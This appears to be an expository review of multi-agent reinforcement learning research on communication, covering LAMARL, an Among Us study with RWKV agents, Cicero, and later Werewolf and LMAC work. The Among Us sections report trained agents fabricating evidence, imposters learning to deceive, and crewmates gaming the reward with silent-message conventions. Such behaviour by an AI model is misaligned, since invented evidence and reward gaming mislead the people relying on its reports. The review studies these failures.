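The loss falls when observations and their own descriptions get similar vectors and mismatched ones get different vectors. With two examples, matching similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 and mismatched similarities of 0.1 and 0.3 give a loss of −1.0. The idea comes from CLIP, where two captions are rarely the same. In a language this small, however, many of the 1,024 examples in a batch must have identical descriptions. Unless the program filters these out, the loss also pushes apart the vectors of observations and descriptions that match.

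As the paper describes them, none of the four losses rewards a speaker for sending a message that helped a partner. Reward can influence the words only indirectly, through the observation encoder that the policy and the decoder share. This removes the main cause of language drift, much as freezing the captioner did in the picture game, but the agents don't learn what is worth saying because the oracle already determines that.

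### Keeping the losses in proportion

The four losses can differ in size by orders of magnitude, and a plain sum would let the largest dominate. Toquebiau and colleagues multiply each loss by a weight β, which they reset at every training iteration k:

βₖ = 1 / Lₖ₋₁.

If the value loss was 50 at the last iteration and the caption loss was 2, their weights are 0.02 and 0.5, and each contributes about 1 to the total. If the caption loss later falls to 0.02, its weight rises to 50. A 10% improvement in any loss therefore counts the same, and training continues to push the agents to describe things correctly even as they get better at it.

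The rule suits losses that stay positive, but the policy and contrastive losses can be negative, and dividing by a negative number would reverse the direction of learning. A loss near zero would make the weight enormous. A working implementation presumably differs from the printed formula, perhaps by ignoring the sign and capping the weight.

### Results on five tasks

Toquebiau and colleagues trained every method seven times on each of five tasks. In all of them, agents see only what is near them.

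| Task | World | Agents | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | Grid | 4 | Catch two prey |
| Foraging | Grid | 4 | Collect resources whose colour shows whether they need one, two or three agents |
| Coordinated Placement | Grid | 2 | Find two landmarks of the same colour and stand on them |
| Simple Color Reference | Continuous | 2 | Reach a landmark that only the partner can identify |
| Predator-Prey | Continuous | 2 | Catch one prey |

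LAMARL was compared with four other methods. In one, the agents did not communicate. In plain emergent communication, each message was two real numbers, and the agents learned what to send from reward. The autoencoder version also used two numbers, but trained them to carry information about the observation. EC-LangGround used four numbers, trained to lie close to the vector that a pre-trained language encoder produced for the oracle's description.

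The results are learning curves showing the median of the seven runs and a 95% confidence interval. LAMARL reached the highest final performance in all five tasks and learned fastest in three. Agents without communication generally did worst. EC-LangGround was the best of the three emergent methods overall, though far behind LAMARL. In Coordinated Placement, however, EC-LangGround did no better than agents without communication, while plain emergent communication came close to LAMARL. LAMARL learned slowly at first in that task.

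LAMARL's consistent lead across seven runs and five tasks is good evidence that the whole system works better than these competitors. It is weak evidence against LangGround as Li and colleagues designed it, because their messages had 256 numbers, not four, and their sentences came from GPT-4 agents and often mentioned the next move.

Toquebiau and colleagues also point to LAMARL's small messages, which averaged 1.19 tokens. The researchers chose the message sizes for the other methods, though, so this doesn't show that emergent communication needs larger messages. Two real numbers could in principle give a prey's exact row and column, which LAMARL's words can't, but the other methods gave agents no incentive to use the numbers that way.

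### Learning to describe without talking

A further experiment on grid Predator-Prey, again with seven runs per version, separated learning the language from using it.

| Version | Learns to describe observations | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| LAMARL | Yes | Its own words |
| Lang+Oracle | Yes | The oracle's words |
| Lang+No Comm | Yes | Nothing |
| No Lang+Oracle | No | The oracle's words |
| Observations | No | Its raw observation |
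| No Comm | No | Nothing |

LAMARL did about as well as Lang+Oracle, so mistakes in the agents' own wording barely hurt their performance. Sending raw observations worked worse than every version that sent words, even though a raw observation contains all the information in the words. A useful message evidently has to leave some information out, and in this case a person had decided what to omit.

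Learning to describe what it sees makes an agent better at the task even if no other agent receives the description. Lang+No Comm did better than No Comm, and Lang+Oracle did better than No Lang+Oracle. This is probably because the language losses also train the observation encoders, which the policy and value networks rely on.

LangGround's sentences might have helped by revealing good moves. LAMARL's oracle describes only what is visible, so copying a skilled player cannot explain LAMARL's gain. The descriptions do indicate which part of the observation matters, but that information need not be in language. Training the same network to output a region number from 1 to 9, or the prey's coordinates, might help just as much, but the experiment does not include this comparison.

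Toquebiau and colleagues also labelled vectors from the agents' communication policy with the oracle's descriptions. Vectors with the same label formed much tighter groups in LAMARL than in EC-LangGround, with silhouette scores of 0.59 and 0.06. The score is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The difference is less impressive than it looks, because the decoder has to produce those same labels from those vectors.

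In every run examined, the groups for north, south, east and west lay around the centre as on a map, with combinations such as north-east in between. The researchers attribute this layout to the combined effect of language and policy training. Some of it could also come from shared words, since "North East" has one word in common with "North" and one with "East", or from the coordinates that the agents receive as input.

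### Mixing agents from different runs

LAMARL agents learn from the same oracle in every training run, so they should understand partners they have never trained with. To test this, Toquebiau and colleagues formed teams of four agents from the best training runs of each method. The teams ranged from four agents that had trained together to four from different runs, and each team played 25,000 games of grid Predator-Prey.

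LAMARL had the highest success rate in every kind of team, and its rate fell only moderately as the teams became more mixed. The rates for plain emergent communication and the autoencoder version fell clearly, while agents without communication were almost unaffected. EC-LangGround's rate fell about as much as that of plain emergent communication, which is surprising because the method is meant to give separate teams a common language. One possible cause is that a four-number message has little room for both language and private information. Another is that each run may have used a separate language encoder, which would give each team different target vectors.

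LAMARL's agents all share one vocabulary, so differing vocabularies can't explain its remaining loss. Teams also develop habits about who searches where and who closes in on a prey, and these can clash even if the agents understand every word. Replacing the messages in mixed teams with the oracle's words would show how much of the loss comes from faulty descriptions. The rest would have to come from how agents respond to messages and to each other's movements.

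These partners are strangers only in a limited sense, because they learned the same words from the same rules for the same task. The test shows that a shared dictionary still works between agents trained from different random starts, which was not true of the 24 equally good codes in the four-object game. The test did not cover partners who use other words.

### Messages inserted by hand

Toquebiau and colleagues describe a final experiment as a test of interaction with people, but nobody played with the agents. The researchers put trained Predator-Prey agents in an empty grid, inserted a message such as "Prey North", and measured how the probability of each action changed:

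change = (probability with message / probability without message) − 1.

A 15-point rise gives 1.5 on this measure if it is from 10% to 25%, but only 0.25 if it is from 60% to 75%.

In the one team tested, the agents generally became more likely to move in the direction a message named, as intended. The effect was less clear for west, because these agents already tended to go west when they heard nothing, and the measure makes changes in a common action look small. The experiment did not measure the team's success at catching prey, so it does not show how much a person's reports would help.

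The design lets a person read a message like "Prey South East" without any training. But if a person typed "bottom right corner", the agents would never have seen those words and would have no pre-trained knowledge to connect the two phrases.

### What someone has to decide in advance

Toquebiau and colleagues mention a discussion of drawbacks in their introduction, but their closing section covers only benefits and future work. The largest drawback is probably that the designer has to know the task well enough to decide that the position of prey is worth reporting and that nine regions are precise enough, and then write rules that recognise each case. These rules are short in a grid world, where the program already stores every object and its coordinates. For a robot with a camera, writing them would require solving much of the perception problem first.

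The agents also cannot say anything the designer left out of the language. They can report only prey positions, so an agent can't announce which prey it is chasing, ask for help or warn that an earlier report is out of date. Even if such a message would be useful, the agents could not learn it from reward, because the decoder learns only from the oracle. Emergent communication does not have this limit, and GPT-4's messages in the rescue task included requests and plans.

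A pre-trained model can partly replace the oracle. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (2022) tested this with single agents that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations in simulated three-dimensional worlds. In a simulated city, agents that judged familiarity from an oracle's captions covered up to three times as much ground as agents using an ordinary visual measure. Agents that instead used a pre-trained image encoder such as CLIP covered twice as much as that baseline, without an oracle or hand-written rules for the city.

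### Structure or pre-training?

LAMARL shows that a structured human language can help agents substantially without a large language model, but not how much a pre-trained model would add. Only EC-LangGround used a pre-trained language encoder, and it also sent numbers where LAMARL sent words, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. Two single-agent experiments come closer to doing so.

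The exploration study included a control that LAMARL lacks. In one version of the study, agents received a bonus for situations that a captioning network, still in training, described badly. The control replaced the oracle's captions with mismatched ones, keeping each caption about as common as before. Agents with the mismatched captions still learned to lift objects faster than agents with the visual measure, but failed at harder tasks such as finding a particular toy. Agents with the real captions did better. So labels can help even when they are mismatched, but it matters a good deal that they group situations meaningfully. The captions only guided exploration, so the result may not fully apply to LAMARL's losses.

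*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) separates the effect of pre-trained weights from the effect of expressing inputs in words. Its agent carries out household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. The researchers turned goals, observations and past actions into text, and trained a language model on recorded examples to choose the next action. They measured success on familiar kinds of task and on goals that combined familiar objects in new ways.

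| Starting weights | Familiar tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, then trained further | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Random, then trained | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Pre-trained and frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |

Pre-training gave no advantage on familiar tasks but an 11-point advantage on new combinations. The wording mattered much less. When the researchers shuffled the whole vocabulary, so that a fork on a table became "brought wise character trees fine yet", success on new combinations was 58.8% with 20,000 examples, against 58.2% for ordinary English. With only 500 examples, English did slightly better, at 22.2% against 18.6%.

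This suggests that pre-trained weights carry something useful besides knowledge of what English words mean. But the agent in that experiment worked alone and only had to act, so shuffling its vocabulary did no harm. The same shuffling would make its messages useless to a human partner.

There is also some evidence that acting on instructions in a small language can teach an agent some of the structure that a language model gets from text. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained an agent from 10,000 demonstrations to follow 108 simple instructions, such as "pick up the blue key". The part of the network that reads instructions started with no knowledge of language. They compared its sentence vectors with those of language models such as LLaMA and found agreement of 0.70 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as high as the agreement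 among the language models themselves. Agreement with two older models, BERT and CLIP, was significantly weaker. The 108 instructions are every combination of six verb phrases, six colours and three objects, so much of the agreement may reflect this regular pattern.

A fair test of pre-training for communication would compare two LAMARL teams with the same network, one starting from a language model's weights and the other from random weights. Both teams would train with the same oracle descriptions for the same situations, the same message length and the same four losses. They would also receive equal tuning and play the same number of games, with the compute used for pre-training reported separately. A second pair of teams with a shuffled vocabulary would show whether English wording matters, and a third pair that predicted region numbers would show whether language matters at all.

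The choice of tests would matter as much as the choice of teams. In situations the oracle covers, LAMARL already does about as well with its own messages as with perfect ones, so pre-training has little room to improve them. The household results suggest testing new combinations instead, for example by removing "South East" from training while keeping "South" and "East". Paraphrases from people, such as "bottom right corner", would be the other obvious place to look for an advantage from pre-training.

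## Among Us: language models trained to talk by reward

LAMARL's agents can report only what the researchers put into their vocabulary. A language-model agent can say anything in English, but it still has to learn which sentences are useful. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) taught agents this without any recordings of people playing or discussing the game. Each agent is a copy of RWKV, a pre-trained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and uses the same weights to choose its moves, sentences and votes. RWKV is a recurrent network, so the computation needed for each new word doesn't grow with the length of the game, which often runs to tens of thousands of tokens per player.

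### A game with a hidden imposter

The game is a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms, and only the imposter knows who the imposter is. The crewmates win if they finish all their tasks or vote the imposter out. The imposter can kill crewmates but must wait between kills, and wins when only one crewmate is left.

Players see only the room they are in. A crewmate doing a task sees nothing until the task is finished, and can miss a murder in the same room. The program describes each player's view in English ("You see Player Green leaving to room 2") and lists the legal actions, each of which has its own token.

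When a player reports a body, the survivors hold a discussion. Each speaks twice, in random order, in messages of up to 20 tokens. They then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game, unless there is a tie, in which case nobody leaves.

Unlike the speaker in a referential game, who knows the answer, a crewmate in Among Us knows who the impostor is only after witnessing a murder. The crewmates therefore have to pool what they saw, and the impostor takes part in the discussion too.

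### Four training signals

The crewmates learn from four signals at once. One is the game reward, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with small extra rewards for finishing tasks. It comes with a KL penalty for moving away from the original RWKV:

L(reward) = −E Σₜ [ γᵗ rₜ − λ · log( π(aₜ | τₜ) / π₀(aₜ | τₜ) ) ].

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ discounts later rewards, aₜ is the action or word chosen, and τₜ is everything the agent has seen, heard, said and done so far. The trained model is π, the original is π₀, and λ is 0.05. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of λ, which would reward the model for moving away from RWKV. The surrounding text makes clear that a penalty was intended.)

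The game reward provides little training signal for conversation, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win when the others outvote it.

The listening loss gives more direct feedback. Before the discussion and between messages, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. The answers don't affect the game. During training the program knows the true imposter q, so it can compute

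L(listen) = −log π(q | τₜ).

The loss requires no human labels. It is 1.39 when a crewmate assigns the imposter a probability of 25% and 0.11 when the probability is 90%.

No such answer key exists for speaking, because nobody can list the right things to say. Sarkar and colleagues instead reward each message by its effect. They add up the probabilities that all living crewmates give the true imposter,

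Bₜ = Σₖ πᵏ(q | τₜᵏ),

and the speaker receives the change since the previous survey, Bₜ − Bₜ′.

Finally, a world-modelling loss, −log π(oₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ), trains the model to predict the next description it receives from the program. This loss helps the recurrent network remember what it has seen, and it also turned out to protect the agents' language.

The imposter trains on the same game reward, but its speaking reward has the opposite sign, so it earns more by making the crewmates less sure of the truth.

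### What one message earns

Suppose Blue is the imposter and has killed one of the four crewmates. The table shows the probability each of the three surviving crewmates assigns to Blue being the imposter.

| Crewmate | Before the discussion | After Green speaks | After Blue replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pink | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Total (B) | 1.25 | 1.65 | 1.35 |

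Green says it saw Blue leaving the room where the body lay. The total rises from 1.25 to 1.65, so Green earns 0.40. Blue then accuses Green, and the total falls by 0.30. Blue earns 0.30 for this because it is the imposter; a crewmate would lose 0.30. If Yellow now repeats something everyone has heard and nobody's opinion changes, Yellow earns nothing.

The formula's total includes the speaker, whose own words become part of the text it reads, so a speaker can earn reward by persuading itself of the right answer. The reward also does not depend on whether the message is true. Green would still earn 0.40 if it had invented the sighting, as long as Blue is the imposter.

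### Most of the gain came from listening

Sarkar and colleagues compared several versions of the crewmates in a two-by-two grid with four tasks each. They trained each version three times. The imposter and one crewmate were always copies of a listening-only model. That model had trained on the listening loss in games where the original RWKV wrote the messages and the players moved at random.

The original RWKV won less than 20% of games, and so did a version with 7 billion parameters. Training on the game reward alone raised the win rate considerably, and the full method about doubled that higher rate. The listening loss produced most of this second improvement, while the speaking reward added relatively little. Sarkar and colleagues point out that RWKV's messages often include suspicions even without a reward for sharing them, and crewmates that listen better can use these messages.

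Sarkar and colleagues also continued training the listening-only model with the game reward alone. The model soon lost its ability to identify the imposter and voted for every player with equal probability.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speaking reward. According to the list of settings, the listening loss had a weight of 3.0 in the full method but 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward, because the weight strongly affected stability. Some of the small gain credited to the speaking reward may therefore come from the higher weight on the listening loss.

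The name "listening" also overstates how much the loss depends on discussion. The loss applies before anyone has spoken, and a crewmate who saw the murder can satisfy it without any messages. In a separate test, training on this loss raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at naming the imposter from 20% to 62%. The discussions in its training data came from the original RWKV, whose messages were mostly unfocused, so the model probably learned more from its own observations than from what others said. Sarkar and colleagues do not report a test in which trained crewmates vote without talking, which would show how much the messages contribute.

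The same test gives some idea of how much the size of the pre-trained model matters. After training, accuracy was 60% for a model with 169 million parameters and 65% for one with 7 billion. A bigger language model was hardly better at finding the imposter. This doesn't show that pre-training was unnecessary, since no agent started from random weights. The training also cost the models some of their general English. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the perplexity of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 6.2 to 7.3, and that of the smallest model from 27.5 to 45.1. (Lower is better.)

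### New maps and adapting imposters

Training games used one of three map layouts, gave each crewmate three to five tasks, and always had four crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues then tested other maps, numbers of tasks and team sizes. The versions generally kept their ranking, and performance didn't drop sharply in any of these new settings.

The shape of the map made little difference to the crewmates' win rate, though small maps were somewhat easier for them because the imposter had fewer chances to kill unseen. The win rate fell with more tasks and rose with more crewmates, largely because the rules let a larger team survive voting out the wrong player. The messages evidently still worked in larger groups, but the higher win rate doesn't show that they worked better.

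A fixed imposter is a weak test, because crewmates can learn tricks that would fail against a cleverer opponent. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained imposters against the crewmates, then crewmates against the new imposters, and repeated this. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the run.

The imposters learned to talk like crewmates and to respond to accusations by accusing others. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to back whatever others claimed, which sometimes helped the imposter. The crewmates won slightly more than half of these games, a good result for a model that began below 20% against a fixed imposter. It is unclear how much of this robustness comes from the discussion training, since the curves don't include crewmates trained on the game reward alone.

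### Noise, silence and leaked actions

Keeping the discussions in English took several attempts. When the KL penalty was too weak, every version that learned from the game reward began sending random tokens within a few rounds of training, and its performance stopped improving. In the translation game, by contrast, the agents kept improving at the task while their English got worse.

The agents sometimes used an action token, such as the one for moving north, in the middle of a discussion. Training on the game reward had made these tokens more probable everywhere, including in speech. The world-modelling loss fixed this because it kept training the model on ordinary sentences.

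When all the crewmates learned together, they found a more inventive shortcut. Each crewmate sent only a line break on its turn, so only the imposter spoke, and everybody voted for the speaker. In another version, the crewmates waited in the starting room and voted out whoever left. Crewmates using these conventions won nearly every game in the first round of self-play, but the conventions would fail if the imposter knew about them or if a teammate did not.

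An empty message has come to mean "I am a crewmate", which is pragmatic drift. The KL penalty doesn't prevent it. If the original RWKV begins a message with a line break 1% of the time and the trained agent always does, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 4.6. With λ at 0.05, the penalty for each silent turn is about 0.23, while the difference in reward between winning and losing is 2.

Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by replacing one crewmate with a frozen copy of the listening-only model, which keeps talking whatever the others do. A team that votes out anyone who speaks will now often eject a fellow crewmate. This works for much the same reason as the fixed listener in the picture game, except that the frozen partner here also speaks. It prevents only conventions that the partner would break, so the other crewmates can still develop habits compatible with its behaviour.

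### False evidence against the right player

The original RWKV's messages tend to drift into role-play. The trained crewmates usually name a suspect, as in "The Imposter is Player Green." Some also offer evidence, for example by saying that Green is leaving the room where the body was found.

Such evidence closely resembles the program's descriptions, and the world-modelling loss trains the agents to produce sentences of this kind. So the messages' clarity comes partly from templates the researchers wrote and partly from RWKV's pre-training.

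Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the crewmates often make up their evidence and say whatever is most convincing. In one game, Yellow found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green then said that the body was in room (1,0) and that Red had killed Blue, who was alive and spoke next. The crewmates voted out Red, who was in fact the imposter.

The project's web page, which describes an earlier version of the work, gives a stranger example. A crewmate says that two named players are not the imposter and then votes for one of them. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues conclude that mentioning a name makes others suspicious even when the sentence is favourable. The trained listeners may therefore take an ordinary English defence of a player as an accusation. When four players are left, a name is enough to single out the imposter, so the rest of the message can be almost anything.

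Sarkar and colleagues consider the untruthfulness potentially dangerous outside the game, and they don't know whether it comes from the small models' poor recall or would persist in larger ones. Both recall and incentive probably play a part. Claiming that a living player has been killed is such a bad lie that it looks more like confusion. But the speaking reward also gives the crewmates an incentive to invent evidence, and a model with a better memory would have the same incentive and be better at inventing it.

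No person played with these agents, although the paper gives coordination with humans as one advantage of natural language. The tests didn't include an unfamiliar teammate either, and the frozen crewmate in the main comparison was the model the agents had trained with. A person who joined the team could read nearly every message, but would need to know that the evidence is unreliable and that naming a player can count against them.

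### Cicero: a planner that tells a dialogue model what to discuss

Three years earlier, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) had introduced Cicero, an agent that could converse capably with people. It was built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once.

Cicero uses separate components to plan its moves and write its messages. A planner predicts what the other players will do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to. It passes these moves, called intents, to a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, which writes a message that fits them. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support there. Several filters then discard messages that are nonsensical,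 contradict the plan or reveal too much.

Cicero's dialogue model learned from 40,408 human games containing about 12.9 million messages. Reinforcement learning trained the planner's estimates of moves and positions, with a penalty for straying from human play. It never changed the dialogue model's weights, so Cicero could learn better plans from reward but could not learn to give words private meanings.

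In 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. No opponent said during a game that they suspected it was a machine. This is much stronger evidence of human-compatible communication than anything in the Among Us study. But a good score in Diplomacy can come from good moves rather than good communication. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen further games with people and finds that Cicero wins mainly through strategy and remains limited at deceiving and persuading.

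Sarkar and colleagues object that this design needs a large archive of human games and that reward can't directly improve the messages. Both points are fair, but keeping reward from changing the messages directly also protected Cicero's English. The design resembles the frozen captioner in the picture game, except that Cicero's planner decides the content before the sentence is written instead of choosing among finished sentences.

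### Reward-trained teams in 2026

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that language drift still occurs in current reasoning models trained on rewards for verifiable answers.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a single model play every part in a conversation. One of their tests was Werewolf, in which villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves. Every player on the winning side received a reward at the end. One side always wins, however badly its members talk, so training reinforced poor messages along with good ones. The models, which had 4 and 7 billion parameters, repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages.

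To deal with this, Jiang and colleagues first trained the model on games between human experts. They then had GPT-5 check each message, removed the reward for unnatural ones, and stopped training when the language deteriorated too far. With these measures, training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%, whereas it easily failed without them. The human games and GPT-5's judgments bring back much of the outside knowledge of language that Sarkar and colleagues had tried to do without.

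In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used one reward for inferring the hidden roles and another for moving other players' votes in the intended direction, much like Sarkar and colleagues' division between listening and speaking. Rewarding only wins gave unstable results. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. With the two rewards, the villagers' win rate in six-player games rose from about 25% to nearly 100%.

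In nine-player games, the trained villagers also won 72% to 96% of the time against nine werewolf models, including some they had not trained against. The trained model controlled every villager, so these games did not test it with new partners.

Zhang and colleagues also collected ratings of complete games on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores for strategy rose from 1.21 to 2.38, while scores for human-like play rose from 1.64 to 2.00, an increase that was not statistically significant (P = 0.067). The trained agents still repeated accusations and wrote mechanically structured messages. The paper describes the raters as human, but one of its checks excludes games in which the model Qwen3.7-Plus was the opponent because it overlapped with the evaluator, so some of the ratings seem to come from a language model. The raters read the games with all roles revealed and did not take part, so the scores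 don't show whether a person could have followed the discussion while playing.

In the same study, an agent that always played the Assassin in Avalon, another hidden-role game, became almost as quiet as the silent crewmates. The Assassin can win for its side at the end of the game by identifying a player called Merlin. The agent learned only from wins and losses, and as it got better at the game, its messages shrank to brief statements of agreement. It had little to gain from talking, since the decisive move was a private guess.

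*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels responses from Werewolf games among various models as desirable or unacceptable, then fine-tunes on those labels. It does not reward individual effects on listeners.

The most direct answer to invented evidence comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Their agents jointly choose the best of several options from a table of ratings, but each agent sees only part of the table. As in Among Us, a message earns reward when it moves the team towards the right answer. The measure is team surprisal,

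Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(correct option | information available to agent i),

and the message is worth the amount by which Φ falls. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 25% to 50% for two listeners, each listener's surprisal falls by one bit and the message is worth two.

Sarkar and colleagues' formula gives the same reward for raising a listener's belief from 1% to 26% as for raising it from 50% to 75%. Rewarding the change in the logarithm of the belief instead gives 4.7 bits for the first and about 0.6 for the second, so a speaker gains more by correcting a teammate who is badly wrong.

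A larger difference is that P comes from a separate program, not from the listening models. The program calculates which option is probably best given the ratings each agent has received. A speaker therefore can't earn reward by exploiting a listener's quirks, such as a tendency to suspect anyone whose name comes up. A statement also earns reward only if it is correct and the speaker had evidence for it, from its own part of the table or from a teammate's report. Fabricating a rating brings an extra penalty.

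Chen and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in this way. All three improved on seven other collaboration tasks, and the agents disclosed more of their private evidence. But the training game has no imposter, and it keeps statements simple enough for a parser to compare with the table. Sarkar and colleagues' program also has access to what each player has seen, so it could withhold the reward when Green reports a sighting that never happened, at least when the sentence is simple enough to check.

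## Language models that set the rules of communication from outside

The crewmates in Among Us learned from reward what to say, and some of them made up evidence. A designer can prevent this by deciding before training what the agents will send, as LAMARL's designers did with their hand-written descriptions. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make this decision. In their method, LMAC, GPT-4.1 receives a description of a game and writes a short Python program that turns each agent's observations into messages. It then revises the program twice. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents train with the finished program, and no language model runs while they play.

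### A scout, ten bombs and a target

One of the test games comes from StarCraft II, a strategy video game. A flying scout called the Overseer starts beside an enemy, the Roach, at a random spot on a map full of cliffs. Ten allies called Banelings start elsewhere and win by reaching the Roach quickly and blowing themselves up together. The Overseer can see the Roach, but most Banelings can't, and agents observe positions only relative to themselves, not as map coordinates.

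The prompt gives the goal and describes in English what each number in the game's state and in an agent's observation means. It specifies that messages should help teammates reconstruct the state without repeating anything they already know or could easily infer. The program may not contain trainable parts.

In the first version, the Overseer sends 14 numbers to every Baneling. Two give the Roach's horizontal and vertical distance from the Overseer, one shows whether the Roach is visible, and eleven identify the sender. Only the Overseer sends anything, so those eleven never change and carry no information.

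### Measuring which agent can work out what

The language model needs to know where its program falls short. Bae and colleagues record 5,000 games played by partly trained agents and train a separate network, the decoder, to reconstruct the full state from one agent's history and the messages it receives. For each agent, fact and time step, they then compute the state-awareness indicator:

χ = 1 if (ŝ − s)² ≤ α, and 0 otherwise.

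Here s is the true value, ŝ is the decoder's estimate, and α is a threshold, set to 0.05 on this map. They compute the indicator once with the message and once with zeros in its place. Suppose the Overseer's horizontal position is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0.40 without the message and 0.55 with it, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.0225, so the indicator rises from 0 to 1.

The table shows how often three of the Banelings and the Overseer could reconstruct the Overseer's position under the first program.

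| Fact | Baneling 1 | Baneling 2 | Baneling 10 | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position, no message | 52% | 47% | 39% | 94% |
| Horizontal position, with message | 64% | 56% | 65% | 95% |
| Vertical position, no message | 38% | 37% | 39% | 100% |
| Vertical position, with message | 98% | 98% | 97% | 100% |

The threshold is loose, since an estimate counts as correct if it is within about 22% of the map's width. If the Overseer were equally likely to be anywhere, an agent that always guessed the middle would be correct 45% of the time, which is roughly how often the Banelings are correct without messages. With messages, they nearly always get the vertical position right but still struggle with the horizontal position. It is unclear why a message about the Roach reveals one coordinate so much better than the other.

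In the recovery step, the language model receives these success rates and its own code, then writes a diagnosis and suggestions. It identified the Overseer's position as the missing information. A Baneling that knows the Roach is just to the right of the Overseer can't use that fact unless it also knows where the Overseer is, so the revised program adds the Overseer's relative position and its recent history.

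The imbalance step deals with differences between agents. The language model now receives the variance of the indicator across the team, which is 0.25 if half the agents succeed and 0.09 if nine in ten do. The variance is 0 whether all the agents succeed or all fail, which is a good reason to improve recovery first.

After the recovery step, Baneling 1 could reconstruct the Overseer's horizontal position 41% of the time early in a game, 79% in the middle and 77% late. The Overseer's rates were 78%, 98% and 100%. If the three stages are equally long, the Baneling's average is about 66%, barely above the 64% before the revision, although average recovery across all facts and agents improved. The language model's diagnosis was that some Banelings couldn't identify the teammates they saw, so it added a fixed reference point centred on the Overseer and ID numbers for the agents in view.

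The agents receive the messages of all three versions together, so the revisions add information but never remove any. Further revisions brought little improvement.

### From messages to actions

The agents learn with QMIX, a standard method for training teams. Each agent's network estimates the value of each action the agent could take, and a mixing network combines these estimates into a single value for the team. The mixing network receives the full state, but only during training.

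The messages don't go straight into an agent's action network. An encoder first condenses the agent's history and messages into 20 numbers, z, which the action network then uses. Three additional losses train the encoder:

- A state loss rewards it for making z sufficient to reconstruct the full state.
- A reliability loss trains it to predict the state-awareness indicator for each fact, so that the agent can distinguish a good estimate from a poor one. A Baneling might then hold back when the Roach's location is uncertain.
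- A cycle loss requires that decoding z into a state and encoding the result gives z again. This discourages the encoder from keeping details that don't help to reconstruct the state.

The full loss is

L = L(QMIX) + L(state) + 0.1 · L(reliability) + L(cycle).

Reward can change how agents interpret a message, but not the code that produces it. It can still influence the messages indirectly, because the later ones include the agents' recent moves, and a team could in principle learn to signal by moving in a certain way.

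### Results on StarCraft, foraging and football

Bae and colleagues trained each method five times. LMAC won 96.2% of games on the Overseer map. It won 75.2% on a second map, where three Banelings have to explode at the same moment, before a medical unit can heal their target. The table compares LMAC with two methods whose agents learn their own messages: SMS, where agents request only the messages they expect to be useful, and TarMAC, where agents weight incoming messages by relevance. Two further versions combine LMAC's encoder and training with messages from SMS or TarMAC.

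| Method | Overseer map | Three-Baneling map |
|---|---|---|
| LMAC | 96.2% | 75.2% |
| LMAC with SMS messages | 59.0% | 23.5% |
| SMS | 56.1% | 21.5% |
| LMAC with TarMAC messages | 25.2% | 16.6% |
| TarMAC | 22.5% | 12.1% |

LMAC's encoder and training improved the results of the learned messages by only 2 to 5 points. Replacing the SMS messages with those from the language model raised the win rate by 37 points on one map and 52 on the other, so most of LMAC's advantage here comes from what the messages contain. However, someone who knows StarCraft could probably list much the same fields, and Bae and colleagues did not test a hand-written program, so these results don't show that choosing the content requires a language model.

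LMAC's lead is much smaller on SMACv2, a StarCraft benchmark that changes the units and starting positions in every game. The table gives win rates ± the standard deviation across runs for the three sets of units.

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMAC | 67.9 ± 2.8% | 58.0 ± 4.0% | 42.2 ± 4.4% |
| QMIX given the full state | 64.8 ± 2.8% | 56.4 ± 2.3% | 40.1 ± 3.4% |
| MAIC (learned messages) | 63.8 ± 3.4% | 51.9 ± 2.4% | 38.6 ± 2.8% |
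| NDQ (learned messages) | 59.2 ± 5.2% | 48.0 ± 4.2% | 38.8 ± 2.9% |
| QMIX, no messages | 61.7 ± 5.4% | 48.4 ± 4.3% | 34.8 ± 4.7% |
| Agents send their full observations | 18.4 ± 1.7% | 16.9 ± 3.1% | 6.8 ± 1.8% |

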